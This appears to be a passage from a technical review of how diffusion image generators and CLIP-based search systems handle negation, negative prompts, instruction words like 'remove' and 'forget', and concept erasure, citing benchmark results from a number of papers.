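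The noun in a prompt matters as well as the negator. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024), Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a man without glasses" scored 0.819 on an object-detector measure of whether glasses were present. Pictures of "a face without glasses" scored only 0.122. The researchers suggest that many training photos of men show glasses that the captions don't mention, so the word "man" alone makes glasses more likely to appear. A negative prompt can counteract that effect too.

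### When the subtraction takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied when negative prompts take effect in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps. They tracked the attention weights that link each word to places in the picture. Attention for "glasses" reached the face within the first four steps when the word was in the main prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The generator makes separate predictions for the two prompts, so the negative prompt has nothing to cancel until the main prompt has produced a face.

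Using a negative prompt only at the start can add the object it was meant to exclude. When the researchers applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps and then removed it, the finished picture had glasses, although the same picture made without a negative prompt had none. Their explanation is that pushing away from an object on a plain background still leaves its outline in the noise, and the main prediction then shifts towards the object. Successive predictions are very similar (cosine similarity up to 0.995), so the shift continues after the negative prompt is removed. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) treats this side effect as useful for getting unusual versions of a subject.

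Ban and colleagues recommend using the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15. They tested this on 1,000 prompts from each of six collections, with GPT-4V and people as judges:

| | Judge | Negative prompt at every step | Steps 5 to 15 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object removed | GPT-4V | 63.5 | 54.2 |
| Object removed | People | 80.4 | 65.1 |

The figures are percentages. The paper's caption reverses the two columns, but the ratio printed beside them fits only the order used here. The shorter window removed fewer objects, but it kept the rest of the picture closer to the original in 83 per cent of GPT-4V's comparisons and 88 per cent of the human ones. Even with the negative prompt on throughout, the unwanted object remained in at least a fifth of the pictures.

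*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) changes the strength of the push instead of its timing. If $p$ is the probability that the current noisy picture contains a lamp, then by basic probability theory the push away from lamps should be proportional to $p/(1-p)$. This ratio is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, 1 when it is 0.5, and 99 when it is 0.99. A constant strength is therefore too high before any lamp has appeared and too low once one is clearly forming. But the generator has to estimate $p$, and *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) objects that small errors have a large effect when $p$ is near 1, where an estimate of 0.98 instead of 0.99 roughly halves the push.

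### Content in the padding states

Li and colleagues point out that negative prompts often change a picture's structure and style as well. In the worked example, the push towards a desk fell from 2.6 to 2.4 because the prediction for "a lamp" also contained some desk. Negative prompts also removed some objects less effectively than others. Li and colleagues' detector score fell from 0.451 to 0.141 for randomly chosen objects, but only from 0.664 to 0.513 for cars.

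Li and colleagues therefore tried to remove the concept from the text before it reaches the image network. Stable Diffusion receives all 77 of CLIP's final states. "A man without glasses" and the start marker take up five of them, and the end-of-text token and its padding fill the other 72. The researchers set some of these states to zero and generated new pictures:

| States set to zero | Glasses in the picture |
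|---|---|
| "glasses" only | Yes |
| All 72 end-of-text and padding states | Yes |
| Both | No |

Deleting the state for "glasses" isn't enough, because the padding states carry content from the whole prompt and the image network can still get the glasses from them. The padding states are also nearly identical. When the researchers replaced the states of a prompt's words with one repeated padding state, the picture kept similar content.

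Setting everything to zero often caused other unexpected changes, so Li and colleagues developed a gentler method, SuppressEOT. It stacks the state for "glasses" and the padding states into a matrix, splits the matrix into components by singular value decomposition, and shrinks each component's strength $\sigma$ to $\sigma e^{-\sigma}$. A component of strength 5 falls to 0.03, while one of strength 0.1 falls only to 0.09. Li and colleagues assume that the strongest components represent the glasses, which is risky because the padding states also represent the man.

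During the first 20 sampling steps, the method then adjusts the text states so that attention to "glasses" moves away from its original pattern and attention to the other words stays the same. Most of the reduction in the detector score comes from this second stage. Shrinking the components lowered the score only from 0.451 to 0.367, and the full method lowered it to 0.132. That is only slightly better than the negative prompt's 0.141, but for cars the full method reached 0.042. The full method adds about half a minute per picture.

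The finding doesn't carry over to every generator. *Negation without Confusion* (Park et al.) measured the similarity between the states of words and those of the padding. In older generators with a U-Net image network, the average similarity was 0.403 and the highest was 0.992. In newer ones built on transformers, the average was 0.024 and the highest was 0.142, so there is little in the padding to remove. The difference probably comes from the text encoder, not the image network, since the newer generators take at least some of their per-token states from T5.

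### Fast generators that run without guidance

Ordinary guidance makes two predictions per step, which doubles the computing time. Many fast generators avoid this through distillation, in which a student network learns to produce in one to eight steps what its teacher produces in dozens. The student usually makes only one prediction per step, so there is no empty prompt for a negative prompt to replace.

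Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* that guidance works badly in a one-step generator. It blends the pictures for the main and negative prompts, and the model has no later steps to correct the result. Their method, NASA, moves the subtraction inside the image network. Each cross-attention layer computes one output from the main prompt and one from the negative prompt, then subtracts a fixed fraction of the second from the first. This adds 1.89 per cent to the computation.

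In a small test with four-step FLUX.1-schnell, the unwanted feature was absent from 23 per cent of pictures with no negative prompt, 30 per cent with forced guidance and 100 per cent with NASA. But the test was easy. One prompt was "A photo of a person" with "male" as the negative prompt, which any picture of a woman satisfies.

Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, set harder problems, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt. Their method, Value Sign Flip, puts both prompts into the same attention calculation:

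$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+;\,K^-]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V^+\\ -\alpha V^-\end{bmatrix}$$

$Q$ comes from the image patches. $K^+$ and $V^+$ are the keys and values of the main prompt, and $K^-$ and $V^-$ are those of the negative prompt. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The minus sign lets attention subtract the lamp's features, which the word "without" can't do in an ordinary prompt.

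The strength of the subtraction also varies across the picture. A patch where a lamp is forming might give 40 per cent of its attention to "lamp" and so receive the lamp's features with a weight of −0.4 if $\alpha$ is 1. A patch of bare wall might give it 2 per cent and hardly change. NASA can't vary the strength this way, because its weights for the negative prompt add up to 1 at every patch.

The minus sign has to go only on the negative prompt's attention values. When Guo and Du reversed the sign of the prompt's whole text embedding, the change had almost no effect, probably because the reversed keys then match the image patches that least resemble the unwanted concept. For generators that process text and picture in one sequence, VSF also masks the reversed copy so that it affects only the picture and doesn't disturb the main prompt.

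Guo and Du tested the methods on 200 pairs of prompts, with two pictures per pair and a multimodal language model as the judge. The scores, in per cent:

| Method | Shows the subject | Lacks the excluded part | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 99.0 | 19.5 | 96.8 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 100.0 | 30.0 | 95.6 |
| NASA | 97.0 | 38.0 | 86.7 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 98.0 | 42.0 | 98.6 |
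| VSF, tuned for removal | 87.0 | 54.5 | 95.2 |

VSF does best, but its stronger setting loses the subject in 13 per cent of pictures. People checked 20 pictures per method and found that the excluded part was absent from 11 of VSF's and 3 of NASA's, which supports the ranking. They gave VSF's pictures a quality score of 82.3, so the judge's score of 98.6 is probably too high.

In the same benchmark, Qwen-Image, a slower generator, left out the unwanted part in 10 per cent of pictures when the main prompt excluded it and in 19 per cent when the negative prompt did. The negative prompt worked nearly twice as often but still usually failed.

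*Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the damage that negative prompts do to the wanted content. Subtracting the lamp vector (0.3, 0.9) directly from the desk vector (1.0, 0.4) leaves (0.7, −0.5), a much weaker desk. The method subtracts only the part of the lamp vector at right angles to the desk vector, about (−0.27, 0.67), which leaves (1.27, −0.27). People preferred its pictures to those of the next-best method by 18.78 per cent. However, little remains to subtract when the unwanted features closely resemble the wanted ones.

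All of these methods adapt a finished model. *PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the subtraction into the distillation, so the student accepts both a negative prompt and an adjustable guidance scale while running the image network only once per step. In its 1,000 test cases, the main prompt mentions the thing that the negative prompt excludes, as in the last row of the desk example. The eight-step image model removed it only 12.08 per cent of the time, though that was more often than its much slower teacher did.

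### DeRO: subtracting in the text embedding

DeRO, Park and colleagues' method from October 2026, needs neither guidance nor a negative prompt field because it replaces the prompt's embedding before image generation starts. As the previous section described, it extracts one main direction from a set of descriptions with the unwanted thing and another from a set without it. For "a bakery with no bread", the second set describes clean, empty shops, and the language model that writes it has instructions to avoid negation words. In each round, the language model writes 20 candidates per set, and a sentence-similarity model picks the closest to the target concept.

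The full algorithm also uses the average embedding of each set, $\mu_\mathcal{S}$ for the wanted descriptions and $\mu_\mathcal{B}$ for the unwanted ones. Multiplying out its steps gives

$$\hat x = 2\mu_\mathcal{S} - \mu_\mathcal{B} + a\,v_\mathcal{S} + b\,v_\mathcal{B}$$

where $v_\mathcal{S}$ and $v_\mathcal{B}$ are the two main directions and the original prompt affects only the numbers $a$ and $b$. The first two terms have the same form as guidance with $w$ = 1, with "an empty shop" as the main prompt and "a shop full of bread" as the negative prompt. DeRO is in effect a negative prompt applied to the text, and it also tells the generator what to draw instead.

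A language model had made the 480 test prompts by adding denials to sentences from the ImageNet validation set. These are the average TIFA scores for all four generators:

| Generator | Unchanged | With DeRO | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.460 | 0.595 | 0.484 (SuppressEOT) |
| SDXL | 0.476 | 0.518 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.512 | 0.610 | – |
| FLUX.1 | 0.661 | 0.842 | 0.826 (NAG) |

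Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) is a method related to NASA that limits how far the subtraction can change the attention output. DeRO performs only slightly better than NAG on FLUX.1. But in a study with 32 people, DeRO's pictures for prompts that excluded an object scored 0.536 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.347 for NAG and 0.115 for the unmodified generators.

Each score is the average over six words: "missing", "empty", "nothing", "nobody", "without" and "no". Nearly half of the gain on FLUX.1 comes from "empty", which rose from 0.450 to 0.951. The score for "missing" fell from 0.845 to 0.765. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, "without" improved from 0.166 to 0.458 and "nothing" didn't change.

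The paper's results are also inconsistent. In its comparison of DeRO's components, the full method scores 0.648 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.556 on FLUX.1. The FLUX.1 score is lower than the 0.661 reported for unchanged FLUX.1 in the main results. The two tests presumably used different prompts or settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### What a negative prompt cannot express

A negative prompt applies to the whole picture. For "a man without glasses next to a woman with glasses", the negative prompt "glasses" discourages glasses on both people. For "a non-red cup on a red tablecloth", the negative prompt "red" also discourages the tablecloth's color, and "a red cup" also discourages the cup itself.

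Relations are even harder to exclude with a negative prompt. A picture of a backpack that is not above a parking meter still has to show both objects, but subtracting the negative prompt "a backpack above a parking meter" may weaken them along with the arrangement. The method also relies on the encoder to represent "above", and CLIP represents relations poorly even in prompts without negation. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore treat negative prompting as a separate task from following a negation written in the prompt.

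Some denials depend on a condition, as in "no umbrellas unless it is raining". Neither the prompt field nor the negative prompt field can express "unless", so a person or a language model would have to decide whether it is raining before entering "umbrellas" as a negative prompt. Park and colleagues note that methods that suppress a concept everywhere struggle with such denials, and they leave relations and logic to future work. "Not all the windows are lit" causes a similar problem, because the negative prompt "lit windows" pushes against every lit window, although the sentence requires only one to be dark.

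## Instruction words such as "forget", "remove" and "ignore"

An image generator subtracts whatever is in the negative prompt, but it has no such operation for the main prompt. If someone types "remove the lamp" into the main prompt, CLIP's text encoder turns the words into vectors as it would any caption. Whether the lamp disappears depends on what the rest of the system has learned to do with those vectors.

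Commands pose a different problem from denials. "A kitchen with no toaster" is true of some photos and false of others, so there is a correct ranking even if CLIP gets it wrong. "Remove the toaster" isn't true or false of any photo, and following it requires a picture to change. "Ignore the background" requires comparing the picture and text differently, and "forget the dog" requires erasing stored knowledge. The text encoder can't do any of these things, because even if it understood English perfectly, it could only return vectors. CLIP's training also did little to make it treat such verbs specially. The contrastive loss handles "remove" like any other caption word, so CLIP probably learned to match it with whatever the accompanying pictures showed, perhaps bottles of stain remover.

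### What "forget" does to the embedding

Few researchers have directly measured the effect of these words. In the clearest case, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten concepts (*Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*). Their prompts began with a sentence such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" and then asked for a picture of him. They compared each prompt's embedding with that of a plain description, such as "a photo of" the concept.

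Adding the instruction lowered the cosine similarity to the description by 0.045 on average. A control prompt that repeated the concept without asking the model to forget it had about the same similarity, so most of the drop probably comes from the extra words. Deleting the concept's name lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting the instruction words changed it by only 0.027.

The pictures hardly changed either. With eight pictures per concept for each type of prompt, their similarity to the description fell by an average of 0.0006. CLIP similarity is an insensitive measure, since it also barely changed in the T2I-NSI benchmark, but the sample pictures still show the painter or his style. Inside the image network, the instruction words received a noticeable share of the attention, while the concept name's share fell by only about 0.004. The network uses the state at "forget", but its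 training never taught it that this state means leaving something out.

The prompts ask for a picture of the thing the model should forget, so a person might not know what to draw either. Zhang and colleagues also tried a consistent request, for an image that doesn't rely on any information or style associated with van Gogh, and Stable Diffusion XL still drew him. But that request uses negation, which image generators fail on anyway. A better control for the command would replace "forget" with "remember". If both verbs moved the embedding equally, the encoder would be responding to the extra sentence but not to its meaning.

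Comparable figures for "remove", "ignore" and "do not show" are hard to find. The evidence for those words is indirect and comes from systems that use CLIP to carry out commands.

### InstructPix2Pix: commands with before-and-after pictures

An image generator can learn to follow commands through CLIP's text encoder. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, turned Stable Diffusion into an editor that takes a picture and an instruction, such as "make it afternoon", and returns the changed picture. Most of the work went into the training data:

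1. The researchers took 700 captions of web pictures and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each. For "painting-of-forest-and-pond", the instruction was "Without the water." and the new caption was "painting-of-forest".
2. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these examples and had it write many more, which gave 454,445 in total.
3. Stable Diffusion drew a picture for the old caption and one for the new. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses attention weights, kept the two pictures alike apart from the edit. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each pair of captions and kept up to four that passed a CLIP-based filter.
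4. They trained the image network to produce the second picture from the first picture and the instruction.

In the pond example, the new caption doesn't mention water, so the generator that drew the training picture never had to process a negator. The editor does receive "Without the water.", and during training it gets a higher loss if it keeps the pond, a training signal that web captions almost never provide.

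The instruction enters the image network the same way captions did, and the paper describes no change to the text encoder. The encoder only has to give "remove the hat" and "add a hat" different vectors, and the image network learns from the training pairs what the difference means. Guidance also helps here, because it exaggerates the effect of the instruction on the given picture.

When Brooks and colleagues trained on less data, the model mostly made subtle or stylistic changes, which suggests that the ability to follow larger commands comes from the training pairs. They also compared their editor with SDEdit, which adds noise to a picture and redraws it from a text prompt with an unmodified Stable Diffusion. SDEdit needs a description, so for the numerical comparison they gave it the caption of the edited picture instead of the command. Even then, it preserved less of the original picture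 for the same amount of change.

*NeIn* (2024), a study of negation in image editing, reports that editing models still struggle to remove things, even though 7 per cent of the instructions in MagicBrush, a common training set, are removal instructions. InstructPix2Pix sometimes changes more than the object named in the instruction.

*Instruct2See* (2025) describes a system in which the verb matters even less. The system only removes obstructions from photos, so the instruction just has to specify the kind of obstruction. It switches an extra module on or off by comparing the instruction's embedding with those of "opaque" and "semi-transparent". The researchers still retrained CLIP's text encoder, because its original training data contained few removal instructions and two instructions with the same goal might get quite different embeddings.

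### UniIR: instructions that choose the type of result

Search engines can also learn to use instructions. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniIR*, trained CLIP ViT-L/14 to search a mixed collection of 5.6 million pictures, texts and picture-text pairs. An instruction such as "Find an everyday image match with caption" comes before each query and tells the model what to look for. The researchers trained one copy of CLIP with the instructions and another on the same data without them. The table gives average recall, mostly within the top five results, in per cent:

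| Model | Search in the whole collection | Search among candidates of the right type only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, no instructions | 7.9 | 32.5 |
| CLIP trained without instructions | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| CLIP trained with instructions | 48.9 | 50.6 |

Plain CLIP never finds the right picture for a caption in the mixed collection, because a text's embedding is closer to those of other texts than to that of any picture. Training with instructions largely solves this. Results of the wrong type, such as a text where the query called for a picture, made up 58.8 per cent of errors for the model trained without instructions and 2.7 per cent for the model trained with them.

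When all the candidates are already of the right type, the instructions add only 1.2 points. They mainly switch the model between kinds of result, which it can learn to do without understanding finer requests. Instruction words still have a real effect on a CLIP text encoder, and the effect carried over to three datasets that Wei and colleagues left out of training. On those datasets, the model trained with instructions had about 10 points higher recall than the one trained without them.

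Giving the instructions to models that had not been trained on them made the results worse. These models process an instruction as more caption text.

### Newer tests of instruction following

Many recent embedding models build on a multimodal language model instead of CLIP and have much higher general scores. *MMEmb-R1* (2026) lists an average of 65.8 for VLM2Vec-7B, one of these models, compared with 37.8 for CLIP and 44.7 for UniIR's version of CLIP on the 36 tasks of the MMEB benchmark. These averages don't isolate the effect of instructions, because a model can do many of the tasks without using the instructions.

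CtrlBench, a test by Schneider, Kerschbaum and Chen (2025), in *ABC*, is built so that the instruction matters. It has 1,000 pictures with five captions each, all of them true, and every caption describes a different part of the scene. The instruction determines which one is correct. A model that always found the right picture's captions but ignored the instruction would get 20 per cent. These are the results:

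| Model | Built on | Correct caption ranked first | Correct caption in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIR | CLIP | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MagicLens | CLIP | 9.7 | 32.9 |
| VLM2Vec | Language model | 24.0 | 61.1 |
| ABC | Language model | 39.7 | 78.9 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that neither CLIP-based model makes real use of the instructions. That is plausible for MagicLens, but UniIR's result is too low to show whether it uses them, since picking captions at random would put the right one in the top ten 0.2 per cent of the time. Something else must have gone wrong with UniIR, perhaps a mismatch between these instructions and the fixed ones in its training.

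ABC's training puts four copies of each picture in the same batch, each with a different instruction and a different correct caption. The model can't tell which of the four captions is correct without the instruction, so the contrastive loss rewards using it. Matched captions would help teach CLIP "no" in the same way. The same process produced ABC's training instructions and those in CtrlBench, though with different pictures, so the comparison probably favours ABC.

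Text-only models have a similar weakness. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested 47 instructions on eight embedding models that had to find the answer to a science question. Seven of the instructions suited the task. Depending on the model, one to four of the seven best-scoring instructions were suitable, and for one of the strongest models, a string of random letters was among the best. Suitable instructions scored higher on average in most models. But in seven of the eight models, the instructions that moved the query's embedding least tended to score best, so good results don't require the model to follow the instruction.

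Myntti and colleagues blame the training and the tests, which both compare a query with wrong documents but rarely with a reworded copy of the query. A model can then succeed by finding text on the same topic, whether the instruction asks for an answer or for a similar question. Performance improved substantially when they added reworded queries as wrong answers during fine-tuning.

Few tests so far combine pictures with detailed instructions. *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026) lists nine instruction-following tasks in MMEB-V3, a newer version of MMEB, all of them text searches. *TRIAD* (2026) tests multimodal search under several constraints at once and finds that models have difficulty with specific requirements.

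### "The same, but remove the hat"

Some search engines accept a picture together with a requested change, a task called composed image retrieval. It is the closest thing to a direct test of "remove" in search. One simple design, which UniIR also uses, adds the picture's embedding to the text's embedding and looks for the candidate closest to the sum.

Suppose the text encoder responds to "hat" and ignores the verb. The similarities below are invented:

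| Request | Candidate | Similarity to the given picture | Similarity to the text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add a hat" | The given picture, without a hat | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| "add a hat" | Same man with a hat (correct) | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| "remove the hat" | The given picture, with a hat | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| "remove the hat" | Same man without a hat (correct) | 0.96 | 0.18 | 1.14 |

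The system gets the addition right without using the verb. For the removal, the unchanged picture scores higher on both measures. To rank the hatless man first, the text embedding would have to match him better than the man in the hat by more than 0.04. A single vector could do this if the embedding of "remove the hat" were roughly the opposite of the embedding of "a hat".

Real systems fail in this lopsided way. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sanity Check on Composed Image Retrieval*, tested 11 of them on FISD, a benchmark of generated pictures with 200 queries in each of six categories. One category is negation, which in this field usually means taking something away. *iSEARLE* (2024), for example, defines it for the older CIRCO benchmark as a request to remove an object from the given picture. The table shows how often some of these systems ranked the correct picture first, in per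 cent:

| System | Approach | Addition | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pic2Word | Turns the picture into a made-up word for CLIP's text encoder | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| LinCIR | Same | 52.5 | 1.5 |
| CLIP4CIR | Trains on triplets of picture, request and result | 67.5 | 4.0 |
| SPN4CIR | Same | 69.5 | 13.0 |
| CIReVL | Combines existing models without training | 53.5 | 17.5 |

Each category has its own 600 pictures, three per query, so the given picture is presumably among the candidates. If so, returning it unchanged would explain the scores near zero. The failures aren't limited to generated pictures. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness on negation queries they selected from CIRR, a benchmark of real photos.

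CIReVL's lead on negation probably comes from the language model in its pipeline. Such methods describe the given picture in words, have a language model apply the change to the description, and search with the result. The later *DCR-TSF* (2026) instructs its language model to leave removed elements out of the final description. If the change is to remove a man's hat, CLIP searches for "a man on a beach" and never receives the words "remove" or "hat". Like deleting "no toaster" from a query, this weakens the match with images that contain the unwanted object but doesn't exclude them.

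Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Composed Image Retrieval Evaluation*, built a larger test, EDIR. They had an image editor change web pictures and used the edited versions as the correct answers, in a collection of 178,645 images. Each of the three categories below has 300 queries, and the figures are again the percentage with the correct picture ranked first:

| Models | Add | Replace | Remove |
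|---|---|---|---|
| Three CLIP-based models, average | 25.2 | 25.0 | 10.7 |
| Ten models built on language models, average | 58.0 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| A model trained on EDIR-style examples | 86.0 | 74.3 | 37.7 |

A replacement request also removes an object, but it usually names the new one, which gives the search something to find. A removal request names only the object that should be gone. Scores for "replace" are close to those for "add", so the lack of a named target seems to matter more than the removal itself.

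The model in the last row trained on 225,000 examples, 15,000 of them removals. Song and colleagues call a category solvable if such training raises its score above 60 per cent or more than 20 points above the average of the other language-model-based systems. Removal meets neither condition. Song and colleagues attribute failures on requests like "remove the hat" and "not red" mainly to weaknesses in the underlying language models, though training on batches of random triplets may also do little to teach the model the verb. Mistakes in the test can't explain the whole gap, because people who checked a sample found that 8 per cent of the supposedly correct pictures didn't match the request.

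### Removing a concept from a generator

Companies sometimes want to permanently remove a concept from an image generator, such as a living artist's style or a real person's face. Writing "forget" in the prompt is a poor way to do this even in principle. A prompt affects one picture and doesn't change the image network's weights, which store the ability to draw the concept. Anyone who wants the concept can leave the instruction out. The instruction also has to name the concept, which makes the image network more likely to draw it.

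Zhang and colleagues note that language models can sometimes suppress a topic on request, which led them to try the same with image generators. But language models have usually been trained on instructions and matching responses, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on images and their captions.

To remove a concept for good, people therefore usually change the weights. Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of fine-tuning. One reduces attention from the image to the concept's tokens. The other trains the network to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty or neutral text. CLIP's embedding of "Vincent van Gogh" can stay the same, because the network has learned to draw something else in response to it.

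Fine-tuning a large generator takes a lot of compute, so other methods calculate the change to the weights directly. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) chooses a change at right angles to the embeddings of the concepts to be kept, which in theory does not affect them. In practice they shift slightly, partly because the state at a word such as "Church" depends on the rest of the prompt and so doesn't exactly match the vector used in the calculation.

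It is also possible to remove a concept while the generator runs. Guidance can do it with a negative prompt that the operator adds to every request. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) changes the prompt's embedding instead:

$$e' = e - \rho\,(e_{\text{erase}} - e_{\text{n}})$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the user's prompt, $e_{\text{erase}}$ that of the unwanted concept, and $e_{\text{n}}$ that of an empty text. $\rho$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the prompt, so a prompt that doesn't involve it stays the same. The formula removes the concept, which the text encoder can't do when given an instruction, so the encoder only has to represent the concept's name. Someone who runs the generator on their own computer could skip this step, whereas a change to the weights is part of every copy they download.
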